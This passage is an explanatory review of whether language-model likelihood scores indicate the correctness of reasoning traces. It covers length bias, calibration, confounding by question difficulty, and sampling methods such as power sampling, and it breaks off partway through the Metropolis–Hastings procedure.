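# Does a language model's likelihood track the correctness of its reasoning, and what happens when the training data is wrong?

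## What is the likelihood of a reasoning trace, and why might it indicate correctness?

Given any text, a large language model computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To answer a question, the model draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. On questions that need some working out, models usually do better if they write intermediate steps first. The steps and the final answer together make up a reasoning trace, which much of the literature calls a chain of thought.

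The model computes a probability for every token in a reasoning trace, so anyone with access to those probabilities can calculate the likelihood of the whole trace without knowing the right answer. Developers use this likelihood to choose among several answers, filter training data, and decide which of a model's own outputs it should learn from. These uses all assume that traces with high likelihood tend to be correct. Whether they are depends partly on which measure is used, because several different quantities are called the model's confidence.

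### From next tokens to whole traces

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Applying that rule token after token to a trace $s = (s_1, \dots, s_T)$ written in response to a question $q$ gives its likelihood:

$$p(s \mid q) = p(s_1 \mid q)\, p(s_2 \mid q, s_1) \cdots p(s_T \mid q, s_1, \dots, s_{T-1}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(s_t \mid q, s_{<t})$$

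Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, start from this formula, which is exact because its factors are the probabilities from which the model draws its tokens. Most people work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum and keeps the numbers readable.

The same rule works with whole steps instead of tokens. *CoTs as Tractable Probabilistic Programs* (Richardson, Feng and colleagues) gives a three-step trace for the question of whether members of the rock band The Police could perform lawful arrests. The model assigns 0.86 to the step that they were musicians, 0.96 to the step that only law enforcement officers make arrests, and 0.53 to the conclusion "no". Multiplying these gives about 0.44 for the whole trace.

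### What length does to the number

Every factor in the product is at most 1, so a further token can never raise the total. Take one trace of 50 tokens, each with probability 0.9, and another of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.95. The first has a likelihood of $0.9^{50}$, about 0.005. The second comes to $0.95^{200}$, about 0.000035, which is nearly 150 times smaller even though the model was surer of every single token in it. The usual repair is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, known as length-normalised likelihood:

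$$p(s \mid q)^{1/T} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(s_t \mid q, s_{<t})\Big)$$

This gives 0.9 and 0.95, and the order reverses.

Richardson and colleagues prove when total likelihood and the per-token average rank two traces differently. If trace 1 has the higher per-token average, it also has the higher total likelihood only when $n_1/n_2 < |\bar\ell_2|/|\bar\ell_1|$, where $n$ is a trace's length and $\bar\ell$ its mean log-probability. With the figures above, the right-hand side is about 2.05, so the trace with the higher average also has the higher total likelihood up to 102 tokens, but not from 103 on. The condition does not depend on whether either trace is correct. They also give an example from a real output, in which a model argued both sides of whether a sea kayak fits into a normal car. The path to "no" had three steps, scored 0.839, 0.99 and 0.951, and the path to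 "yes" had two, scored 0.921 and 0.92. The "no" steps are slightly better on average, but the products are 0.79 for "no" and 0.85 for "yes", so "yes" ranks higher because its path is shorter. *Confidence over Time* (2026) calls this problem "severe length bias" and rejects total likelihood as a confidence score for long reasoning.

Averaging likelihood over tokens doesn't remove the effect of length. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda et al., 2025) regressed several scores on output length, on data that included Llama 3.1 8B's answers to 2,000 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Longer outputs looked less certain by total likelihood but more certain by perplexity, which is one over the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Some of the length effect is real, since accuracy on GSM8K also falls as outputs grow, presumably because harder problems take more steps. But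 difficulty doesn't explain why two traces for the same question differ in length, and the longer one may just be more careful.

Average log-probability also favours solutions with longer steps. In *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected 20 solutions to each of 800 maths problems from four models, scored them with a small base model and kept the five with the highest average log-probability. These had longer steps than the rest. The first token of a step is nearly always improbable, because the text could go in many directions at that point. In their examples, a "Wait" that opens a step has a log-probability between −6 and −7, or a probability of roughly 1 in 400 to 1 in 1,100. One such token lowers the average more in a short step, which helps explain why a 13-token step averages −1.86 and a 58-token step averages −0.41.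 The per-token average therefore partly measures how the text is divided into steps. The simplest remedy Wang and colleagues suggest is to leave the first token of every step out of the average.

Length normalisation may matter less for some purposes. When Zenn and Geiping switched from total to per-token log-probability, its rank correlation with correctness across the questions in a dataset hardly changed. Papers also differ in which tokens they average over. For reasoning questions, *LUMOS* (2026) computes the geometric mean over the question, reasoning and answer together, while other work scores only the answer's tokens, so two figures called "length-normalised likelihood" may not be comparable.

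### Three other quantities that get confused with likelihood

Consider a small problem: a tray holds 6 rows of 8 eggs and 12 of them break, so how many are left? The answer is 36, and a model can reach it by a great many traces that differ only in wording. The probability of the answer is the sum of the likelihoods of all of them:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{s \text{ ending in } a} p(s \mid q)$$

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 36. A model can produce 100 differently worded traces that end in 36, each with likelihood 0.006, and one trace that ends in 34, with likelihood 0.02. (Real likelihoods are far smaller, but the arithmetic is the same.) The most likely single trace is wrong, but the likelihoods of the traces ending in 36 add up to 0.6, against 0.02 for 34. Nobody can list every trace, so researchers estimate these sums by sampling. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*,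 Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 responses to each question, grouped them by answer and took each group's share as the answer's probability. Majority voting, which returns the most common answer among several samples, picks the answer with the largest share.

Entropy describes the spread of the next-token distribution at one position:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid q, s_{<t}) \log p(v \mid q, s_{<t})$$

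where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. It takes no account of which token the model then drew. If one token has probability 0.99 and another 0.01, the entropy is very low, about 0.06 in natural-log units. Should the draw happen to land on the second token, its log-probability is −4.6, and the likelihood of the trace drops a hundredfold at a point of low entropy. High entropy, for its part, need not mean doubt about any fact. At the start of a sentence it often reflects the number of ways to begin one.

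A model can also state its confidence in words. When it writes "I am 80% sure", the 80 is generated text like any other, and no rule ties it to the probabilities of the tokens before it. In the trace about The Police, the stated confidences are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8. The claim that the band were musicians has the lowest stated confidence, but the conclusion was the weakest step by token scores.

How well an answer's likelihood indicates its correctness depends on the text before it, even when the answer stays the same. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested this with five open models on four question-answering datasets. They kept each short answer, its stated confidence and its correctness grade fixed, and varied only the text before the answer when they measured its token probabilities. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt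 that had produced the answer. The chance that a right answer outscored a wrong one also rose, from 0.568 to 0.757, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. In 8 of the 20 pairings of model and dataset, changing the text clearly switched whether token probability or stated confidence was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. A reasoning trace is much longer than these answers, but its likelihood depends on the preceding text by the same formula.

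### Right answers from wrong steps

"Correct" also needs splitting in two. Here is a trace for the egg problem:

> 6 × 8 = 46. 46 − 12 = 36. There are 36 eggs left.

Both calculations are wrong. The first comes out 2 too low and the second 2 too high, so the errors cancel and the answer is right. The trace has answer correctness but not step validity, which would require its steps to follow from the question and from one another. A trace can also have a valid first step (6 × 8 = 48) and an error in the second (48 − 12 = 38) that makes the answer wrong.

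Most studies measure whether the answer is correct, because a program can compare a final number with a reference, whereas judging the steps takes a person or another model. Training often ignores the steps too. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning for reasoning explicitly rewards only a correct answer, whether or not the trace is valid, so the egg trace above would receive the full reward. Evidence that likelihood tracks correct answers therefore does not establish that it tracks sound steps.

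### Models, calibration and sampling

A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A post-trained model is a base model that has been trained further on examples of good responses, human preferences or rewards for right answers. Only the base model's probabilities directly estimate how the training text continues.

A predictor is calibrated if 70% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.7 are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model that assigns 0.7 to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. Its scores are still useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Conversely, a score can rank answers well even if its absolute values are meaningless, and trace likelihood is at best a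 score of that sort. A likelihood of 0.000035 doesn't mean the answer has a 0.0035% chance of being right. The useful test for traces is therefore whether right ones score higher than wrong ones, while calibration in the strict sense applies to answer probabilities and stated confidence.

The evidence suggests that base models' answer probabilities are generally better calibrated than those of post-trained models, though not in every setting. In more than 650 evaluations, Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models, including small ones, were well calibrated in nearly all cases where they answered in a word or a sentence. Post-trained models were often overconfident. Base models that wrote out their reasoning first were underconfident on maths. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, even though it made up only a weak plurality of the samples. *Calibrating LLMs with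 Semantic-level Reward*, a 2026 paper, plausibly suggests that training with right-or-wrong rewards damages calibration because such rewards carry no penalty for being confidently wrong. It is hard to tell from outside how far this affects the leading commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

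Temperature is a setting that changes how a model draws its tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, at temperature 0.25, two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 become about 0.84 and 0.16. Temperatures below 1 favour already likely tokens at each position separately.

Self-correction is a model's revision of its own reasoning, either while writing it or afterwards. To revise a step, the model needs some sign that the step is wrong. If the only sign is the probability it assigns to the step, it will not correct a mistake it is confident in. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it, which makes their own mistakes harder to detect this way.

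### The simple case for the link

Likelihood might indicate correctness because most of the text a model learns from is right, and training moves the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in that text. Right continuations should therefore be more likely than wrong ones. Zenn and Geiping describe roughly this intuition and call it too simple.

The middle step has solid mathematics behind it. Training minimises the average of $-\log p$ over the training text, and by the chain rule the loss on a passage is the sum of the losses on its tokens. For any context, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies of the continuations. If 95 out of 100 texts that multiply 6 by 8 write 48 and the other five write 46, the best a model can do is to put 0.95 on 48. Real models do not reach this optimum everywhere, but the argument needs only a weaker condition. Nakkiran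 and colleagues consider a model that is 70% confident on some group of questions and right on only 60% of them. The model could reduce its loss simply by lowering its confidence on that group, and they think such an easy improvement is unlikely to remain after training. This requires the model to be able to predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. It probably can for the capital of France but usually cannot for a long calculation, which would explain why calibration broke down when base models reasoned at length.

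Two predictions follow from this argument. Across different questions, likelihood should be higher where the training texts agree than where they are split, so responses with higher likelihood should more often be right. Among traces for the same question, the correct ones should have higher likelihood than the wrong ones. The second prediction is weaker even in theory, because the frequencies are totals for each answer over all its wordings, and the most likely single trace can still belong to a wrong answer, as in the egg example. The measured correlations differ considerably between the two comparisons.

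Both predictions require the training data to be mostly right on the question at hand. A body of text can be 99% accurate and still be mostly wrong about one question, if a misconception appears in print more often than its correction. The same training that favours 48 will then favour the mistake. The number of errors needed for this to happen depends on whether they agree with one another.

They also depend on the model having learned the data's distribution well. Almost none of the long traces a model writes appear word for word in its training text, and on a new problem the model has no frequencies to match, so it has to extrapolate from problems that looked similar. Post-training then deliberately moves the probabilities away from the data's frequencies.

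## How well does likelihood separate correct from incorrect reasoning?

A score can be high on easy questions and low on hard ones and still be useless for choosing between two answers to the same question. Predicting which questions a model will get right and predicting which answer to a given question is right therefore need separate tests. Zenn and Geiping ran both, and also tested whether accuracy rises when a change in how a model samples tokens makes its output more likely.

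### Four comparisons

The paper tests models with at most 8 billion parameters from three open families, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3. It lists 14 models, seven base models and a post-trained version of each, though in one place it gives the total as 12. Each model answered up to 500 questions from each of six benchmarks. MATH500 contains competition maths problems, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and MedQA has questions from medical licensing exams. The MMLU questions are exam questions in abstract algebra, anatomy and astronomy. HumanEval tests whether a model can write short Python programs, and IFEval tests whether its responses follow instructions about their form.

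The responses came from eight decoding methods, procedures for turning next-token probabilities into text. Four adjust the probabilities one token at a time, by lowering the temperature or ruling out improbable tokens. The other four (beam search, best-of-N and two versions of power sampling) favour sequences that are likely as a whole.

In the first comparison, only the question changes, while the model, benchmark and decoding method stay fixed. In most settings, responses with higher likelihood were correct more often. The correlation was strongest on MATH500, for both base and post-trained models. It was weaker but still mostly positive on GPQA, HumanEval, MedQA and MMLU. The decoding method made little difference.

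These correlations can be high even when likelihood barely separates correct from incorrect responses, because they are computed from group averages. Zenn and Geiping sort the responses by log-likelihood, divide them into ten equal groups, and correlate each group's average log-likelihood with its accuracy. Averaging within groups removes the scatter of individual responses. If accuracy rose evenly from 45% in the lowest group to 55% in the highest, the grouped correlation would be close to 1, but the rank correlation over individual responses would be about 0.06. For Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH500, the ten points lie almost on a straight line. The paper's appendix also reports rank correlations, which show the same pattern across benchmarks and models with less extreme values.

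IFEval is the exception. Its correlation was negative for base models, often strongly, and slightly positive for post-trained ones. Zenn and Geiping suggest that base models may have seen little instruction-following data, or may fail to separate likely text that follows the instructions from likely text that breaks them. As an example of the second explanation, ordinary writing usually contains commas, so the most natural continuation of a prompt that forbids them is one that ignores the instruction.

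Likelihood was also more informative where the model was more accurate. Across combinations of model, benchmark and method, the correlation between likelihood and correctness rose with accuracy (r = 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones). At low accuracy, a base model's likelier responses were sometimes less accurate. Zenn and Geiping find it surprising that likelihood is less informative for base models, since these have a reputation for better calibration. I think the two findings are compatible, because Nakkiran and colleagues measured the probabilities of answers, not of single responses.

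Two more comparisons keep the questions fixed and change the decoding. Moving a method's settings in one direction nearly always made responses likelier, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. Even at its best setting, no method reliably beat plain low-temperature sampling across the benchmarks. In their abstract on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Zenn and Geiping are more favorable to power sampling, reporting that it often gives responses that are both likelier and more correct than low-temperature sampling does.

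The fourth comparison matters most for choosing among answers. Zenn and Geiping took 32 responses to each question at temperature 0.25 and computed the rank correlation between log-likelihood and correctness for each question. The correlations were spread about evenly on both sides of zero, and only MATH500 had a positive average. They tended to be higher on questions the model answered correctly more often, but varied widely. This may be because likelihood measures how typical a response is of the model. Incorrect responses are unusual on questions the model mostly gets right, so they often have lower likelihood, while on questions it mostly gets wrong, the correct responses are the unusual ones and often have lower likelihood.

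This also fits what happened when they weighted votes by likelihood. For low-temperature samples, weighted voting mostly gave lower accuracy than ordinary majority voting.

These results cover only fairly short responses. Power sampling takes a lot of compute, so Zenn and Geiping stopped every response at 3,072 tokens and ran the post-trained Qwen3 models without their thinking mode, in which the model writes a long trace before it answers. When they turned thinking on in a separate experiment with the same limit, accuracy fell on three of the six benchmarks, mostly because the model hit the token limit before giving an answer. They report accuracy and length for that experiment but no correlations, so it doesn't show how likelihood behaves in long reasoning. The low temperature also makes the 32 responses to a question resemble one another, which may hide a relationship that more varied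 samples would show.

### How difficulty produces the correlation

Differences in difficulty between questions can produce a strong correlation between likelihood and correctness across questions, even when there is none among the responses to any single question. The table below adapts an example from *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026). A model answers two questions ten times each, and all ten responses to the same question have the same log-likelihood.

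| | Easy question | Hard question | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of each response | −20 | −60 | −20 or −60 |
| Correct responses | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is chance. The two questions together give 100 pairs of a correct and a wrong response. In 81 pairs, the correct response comes from the easy question and the wrong one from the hard question, so the correct one scores higher. Another 18 pairs are ties within a question, and in the last pair the wrong response scores higher. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.9.

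If we add 1 to the log-likelihood of every wrong response, every wrong response has a higher likelihood than every correct response to the same question. The AUROC for each question is then 0, but the AUROC for both questions together is still 0.81.

Harder questions tend to lower likelihood because their traces are longer and the model is less sure of individual tokens. MATH500's problems vary widely in difficulty, so this probably explains part of its strong correlation. Difficulty can't explain all of it, because the average correlation within questions was also positive.

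Zhou and colleagues then made both comparisons on the same responses, from five reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and two versions of Gemma 4. The questions came from AIME, a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, and from a subset of GPQA. They used AUROC for the comparison within a question. For the comparison across questions, they averaged the score over all responses to each question, then checked how often the question with the higher accuracy in a pair also had the higher average score. The across-question result was higher than the within-question AUROC for every model and every score they tried.

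Their scores are close relatives of likelihood. Each one measures how concentrated the next-token distribution is at a position and then averages over the trace. The nearest to likelihood is the log of the highest next-token probability, which equals the log-probability of the drawn token whenever the model draws its top choice. On both Qwen models and the larger Gemma, this score and negative entropy ranked correct responses to the same question no better than a coin toss, or only slightly better. Two other scores did better on those models. One is the gap in log-probability between the first and the twentieth candidate. The other is self-certainty, which averages over the $K$ likeliest tokens, here 20:

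$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \log p_j$$

Self-certainty is high when the model gives most of the candidate tokens a probability near zero. If two tokens have a probability of almost 0.5 each and the next 18 have one in a million each, self-certainty is about 12.5. If one token has 0.9 and the other 19 share the remaining 0.1 equally, it falls to about 5.0, even though the highest probability has gone up. So when a model splits its probability between two good wordings, its likelihood drops but its self-certainty can stay high. That may be why self-certainty did better within questions, but it doesn't work for every model. GPT-OSS-20B stayed near chance on all four scores, while the smaller Gemma did comparatively well on all of them.

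The type of text also affects these averages. In all five models, digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation had higher certainty than word-like tokens, and later pieces of a word had higher certainty than the first. A solution with many formulas and little prose can therefore score higher even if it is wrong. Leaving the later pieces of words out of the average did not consistently improve the ranking.

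Zhou and colleagues found that certainty near the beginning of a trace reflected how hard the question was for the model. Information about whether a particular response was correct was weaker and concentrated near the end. For four of the five models, certainty in the final answer's tokens gave the best ranking of responses to the same question. They used the early scores to decide how many responses to draw and the late scores to weight the votes. This gave an accuracy of 79.54%, against 78.71% for majority voting over 256 responses, and used 17.6% as many tokens. The reduction in tokens came from the early scores, and the gain from weighting depended on the model.

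At least some confidence scores help distinguish correct from incorrect responses to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of responses to the same question, one correct and one wrong, and counted how often the more confident one was correct. That share rose smoothly with the gap in confidence, so a larger gap is stronger evidence that the more confident response is correct.

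### The course of uncertainty along a trace

A total or an average ignores the order in which a model's uncertainty rises and falls. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld and colleagues keep some of that order. At every token they compute the entropy, the value $p(1-p)$ for the token's probability $p$, and an estimate of how much that probability would shift if the model's parameters were slightly different. They compute these for both the next token and the model's eventual answer, which gives six curves per trace. They summarise each curve with five numbers: its average in the early, middle and late parts, its slope, and how closely it follows a straight line. They then train a simple classifier (logistic regression) to predict from these 30 numbers whether the final answer is right.

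The table compares the AUROC of these profiles with that of self-certainty on GSM8K and on ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems.

| Model | GSM8K, profile | GSM8K, self-certainty | ProntoQA, profile | ProntoQA, self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.783 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.566 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5B) | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
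| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen (1.5B) | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 3 (0.6B) | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |

The profiles clearly do better on GSM8K for four of the five models. For Llama 3.1, they also beat the 0.702 reached by an earlier method that analyses the model's internal computations. On ProntoQA, only Llama 3.1 shows a large gain, and two of the other models are close to chance.

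None of these figures comes from comparing traces for the same question. Grünefeld and colleagues always had the model take its most probable token, which yields one trace per question, so the AUROC only compares traces from different questions. Differences in difficulty alone might explain much of a score of 0.8. They also reached 0.801 on GSM8K with only the first 300 tokens and conclude that errors can be detected early. But a measure of difficulty would also be expected to give an early signal, given where Zhou and colleagues found information about difficulty.

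Grünefeld and colleagues estimated how sensitive predictions were to the model's parameters. In wrong traces, the steps were more sensitive than in correct traces, but the final answer was less sensitive. They take low sensitivity as a sign that training supports a prediction well, so on their reading the wrong answers were closer to the training data than the right answers were. The estimate rests on an approximation that they say nobody can strictly verify, so I would treat this as a lead to follow up.

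In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B write 128 traces for each of 3,600 questions, 1,200 each from GSM8K, MATH and MMLU. This makes it possible to compare traces that answer the same question. They trained a small neural network, NeuralConf, to predict whether a trace was correct using only the self-certainty values of its last 2,048 tokens. NeuralConf had a higher AUROC than a plain average of self-certainty over the end of the trace, at every length they tested. Values near the end of a trace were generally more informative about correctness than earlier ones.

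Liu and colleagues' AUROC curves pool the traces of all 300 test questions, so they mix comparisons between traces of the same question with comparisons between traces of different questions. The researchers kept the test questions out of the training set, which stops the network from memorising particular questions, but it can still learn what the values typically look like on hard questions.

Using NeuralConf's scores to weight votes among responses to the same question raised accuracy only slightly over majority voting, from 93.33% to 94.07% on GSM8K, from 94.67% to 94.93% on MATH and from 81.67% to 82.40% on MMLU. With 300 test questions, that is about two more right answers on GSM8K, one on MATH and two on MMLU. The small gains don't prove that the scores rank traces badly, because weighted voting can choose a wrong answer even when the ranking is perfect. In an example from Zhou and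 colleagues, four wrong responses share an answer and score 1 each, so their answer beats the single correct response, which scores 2, by 4 to 2.

The signal also depends on the task and the model. On ReClor, a multiple-choice reasoning benchmark with plausible wrong options, the same method was only slightly better than chance with the 1.5B model but much better with a 7B model.

### When the right answer is improbable text

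The likelihood of a piece of text depends partly on how common such text is, whatever the question. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, isolated this effect with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW. The experimenters could vary the probability of the right answer without changing the decoding steps, which are the same whether the hidden word is common or meaningless.

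They sorted seven-letter strings into five groups by the probability that GPT-2, an older model, gave them. The most probable group contained words such as "mariner", and the least probable contained strings such as "xcbrouw". When GPT-4 decoded them letter by letter, its accuracy ranged from 26% to 70% depending on the probability of the answer. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters, so it could evidently carry out the shifts. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends.

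Probability was one of three influences on accuracy. Accuracy also generally fell as the shift needed more steps, which suggests that the models worked through the procedure with some chance of error at each step. It jumped, however, at a shift of 13, which takes the most steps but is by far the most common in online text. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning was a noisy version of the real procedure, mixed with memorisation and a bias towards probable outputs. That bias makes likelihood a poor guide to correctness when the right answer is unusual. If a model turns a strange but correct string into a familiar word, the mistake may well have the higher likelihood.

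Training for reasoning reduced the effect of an answer's probability on accuracy but, at least in 2024, did not remove it. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier test in which GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher with 51% accuracy when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, got 92% on the most probable shift-cipher answers and 47% on the least probable. The effect also appeared when o1 decoded Pig Latin, swapped articles with the words before them and reversed lists of words. On all four tasks, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. These figures may overstate the effect in current models, which have improved a great deal since then.

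### Evidence about the steps

The evidence so far concerns final answers. There is much less evidence on whether the reasoning steps are valid, and most of it comes from measures other than the likelihood of those steps.

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, had GPT-4o label 15,282 traces from 15 small open models, some of which also take images. One label recorded whether the certainty expressed in a trace matched the strength of its reasoning. For the text-only models, the two matched in 95.9% of traces with sound reasoning but only 3.4% of lucky guesses, where the answer is right but the reasoning is wrong. The label also predicted which answers to the same question were correct. On 250 MATH500 problems with eight traces each, traces where the two matched were more accurate than the others by 31 percentage points for the thinking version of Qwen3-4B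 and 52 points for the ordinary version. Expressing doubt, by itself, had almost no association with accuracy for the thinking version and was associated with slightly lower accuracy for the ordinary one.

These effects are large, but I'd discount them. GPT-4o had the correct answer when it assigned the labels, so it was unlikely to label a confident argument for a wrong answer as well calibrated. Among the text-only models, 99.6% of the traces with this label had the right answer, which is hard to explain by the quality of the reasoning alone. The label also describes a trace's wording, not the probabilities of its tokens.

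The study is more useful for showing how often flawed reasoning still leads to the right answer. In MATH500 traces where GPT-4o found at least one failure, thinking models still reached the right answer 40.8% of the time and ordinary ones 17.8%. Some of these cases are included by definition, because Nyandwi and colleagues count a lucky guess as a failure.

The probability of the answer can also be high when a reasoning step is false. In *CoRA*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example of a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is a swallow. The model chose that answer with a probability close to 1, after a rationale that claimed bats lay eggs. They compute this probability over the answer options, given everything the model has written up to that point, so it measures how firmly the model has settled on an option.

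Grünefeld and colleagues give only one example of how uncertainty relates to the location of an error inside a trace. Qwen 3 had to calculate how much more likely one die result was than another. In the incorrect trace, it calculated the probabilities correctly but gave their ratio, while the reference answer was their difference. Uncertainty rose to about 2.4 times the surrounding average at the sentence where it gave the ratio. But uncertainty also peaked many times earlier, and the largest peaks were at the start of the trace and at the heading before the final answer, so looking for the error at the highest peak would have missed it.

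None of these studies tests whether a model finds a valid step more likely than an invalid one at the same point in a trace. A fair test would need a judge who assesses the steps' validity without knowing the final answer, and pairs of steps with similar length and wording, since both affect likelihood regardless of validity.

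## Does choosing likelier reasoning give better answers?

Zenn and Geiping found no consistent link between likelihood and correctness among responses to the same question. Yet several methods choose among such responses by likelihood, some with large reported gains. Most of these methods build on a theory of self-improvement called sharpening, from *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024).

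### Knowledge that is easier to score than to generate

Huang and colleagues suggest that a model could improve by learning only from its own outputs, despite receiving no new information, because it contains knowledge that ordinary sampling rarely brings out. Computing the likelihood of a finished response takes one pass of the model over the text, but finding the most likely response is much harder because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. In the worst case the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

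They define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards responses that score higher on some measure of the model's own certainty. Their theory mostly uses total log-likelihood as the score, so a perfectly sharpened model would always return the most likely response. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, only approximates this, because a likely first token can lead to unlikely continuations.

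Huang and colleagues tested the idea with best-of-N sampling on seven models and six tasks. They drew 50 responses to each question and kept the one with the highest likelihood. This was often more accurate than greedy decoding. For some model-task pairs, they also fine-tuned the model on the selected responses, and its performance improved too.

They also plot the likelihoods of one model's responses to MATH dataset questions, and the correct responses clearly have higher likelihoods. That plot pools different questions, so differences in difficulty could produce the gap. The best-of-50 result is better evidence because it comes from choosing among responses to the same question.

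The theory also requires what Huang and colleagues call coverage: the base model must already put enough probability on high-quality responses. Suppose the likeliest response to a question has a probability of 0.01. A batch of 50 samples then has a 39% chance of containing it, and raising that chance to 95% takes 299 samples. Any particular long trace has a probability far below 0.01, so in practice best-of-50 returns the likeliest of the 50 samples, which may not be the model's likeliest response. Huang and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on selected responses works if coverage is sufficient, and that reinforcement learning can work without sufficient coverage by deliberately exploring unusual responses.

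"Works" here means that the model learns to produce high-likelihood responses. The proofs do not show that these responses are correct. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the tacit assumption that the likeliest response is a useful form of hidden knowledge. When a model's likeliest response is wrong, better coverage only makes that wrong response easier to find.

### Raising a whole trace to a power

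Always returning the likeliest trace is the extreme form of sharpening. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use a milder form called power sampling. They raise the likelihood of every possible trace to a power $\alpha$ above 1 and rescale the results to sum to 1:

$$p_\alpha(s \mid q) = \frac{p(s \mid q)^\alpha}{\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid q)^\alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 1$, $p_\alpha$ is the model's own distribution. At $\alpha = 4$, a trace that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, all the probability moves to the most likely trace. Zenn and Geiping show that $p_\alpha$ maximises the expected log-likelihood plus $1/\alpha$ times the entropy, so raising $\alpha$ trades variety for likelihood.

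Power sampling applies the power $\alpha$ to the probability of a whole trace, while sampling at temperature $1/\alpha$ applies it to each next-token distribution separately. The table shows the difference for two-token texts in which each token is either a or b. It adapts an example from Karan and Du, whose original probabilities add up to only 0.90.

| Text | Model | Power 2 | Temperature 0.5 |
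|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ab | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| ba | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| bb | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

The likeliest text is ab, and power sampling raises its probability from 0.44 to 0.55. Low temperature reduces it to 0.38. It compares only the first tokens, where b has a total of 0.56 and a has 0.44, and it increases b's lead before the second token comes into play. In general, the weight that each method gives to a next token $x_t$ is

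$$\text{power: } \sum_{x_{>t}} p(x_{\le t}, x_{>t})^\alpha \qquad\quad \text{low temperature: } \Big(\sum_{x_{>t}} p(x_{\le t}, x_{>t})\Big)^\alpha$$

where the sums run over all possible continuations. Power sampling therefore gives more weight to tokens with a few very likely continuations, and low temperature to tokens with many less likely ones.

Karan and Du argue that choosing likelier reasoning helps because a few early tokens often decide whether a solution succeeds. An early token can have a high probability because many continuations follow it, even if none of them is especially likely. But favoring solutions that are individually likely also counts against a correct answer that the model can reach in many different ways, since each way has only a small share of the probability.

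### How Karan and Du draw the samples

Nobody can compute the sum in the denominator of $p_\alpha$, because it runs over every possible trace. Karan and Du avoid it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method from statistics that needs only the ratio of two probabilities, so that the denominator cancels. Their version builds a trace in blocks:

1. Extend the text by 192 tokens, drawn from the base model at temperature 0.25.
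2. Pick a position at random anywhere in the text so far.
3. Keep everything before that position and rewrite the rest of the text, up to the end of the current block, at the same temperature.
4. Compute the acceptance probability $A$ from the old text $x$ and the rewritten text $x'$.
5. Switch to the rewritten text with probability $A$, and otherwise keep the old one.
6. Do steps 2 to 5 ten times, then return to step 1 for the next block. Stop when the response ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

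The acceptance probability is

$$A = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(x')^\alpha}{p(x)^\alpha} \cdot \frac{p_{\text{prop}}(x \mid x')}{p_{\text{prop}}(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

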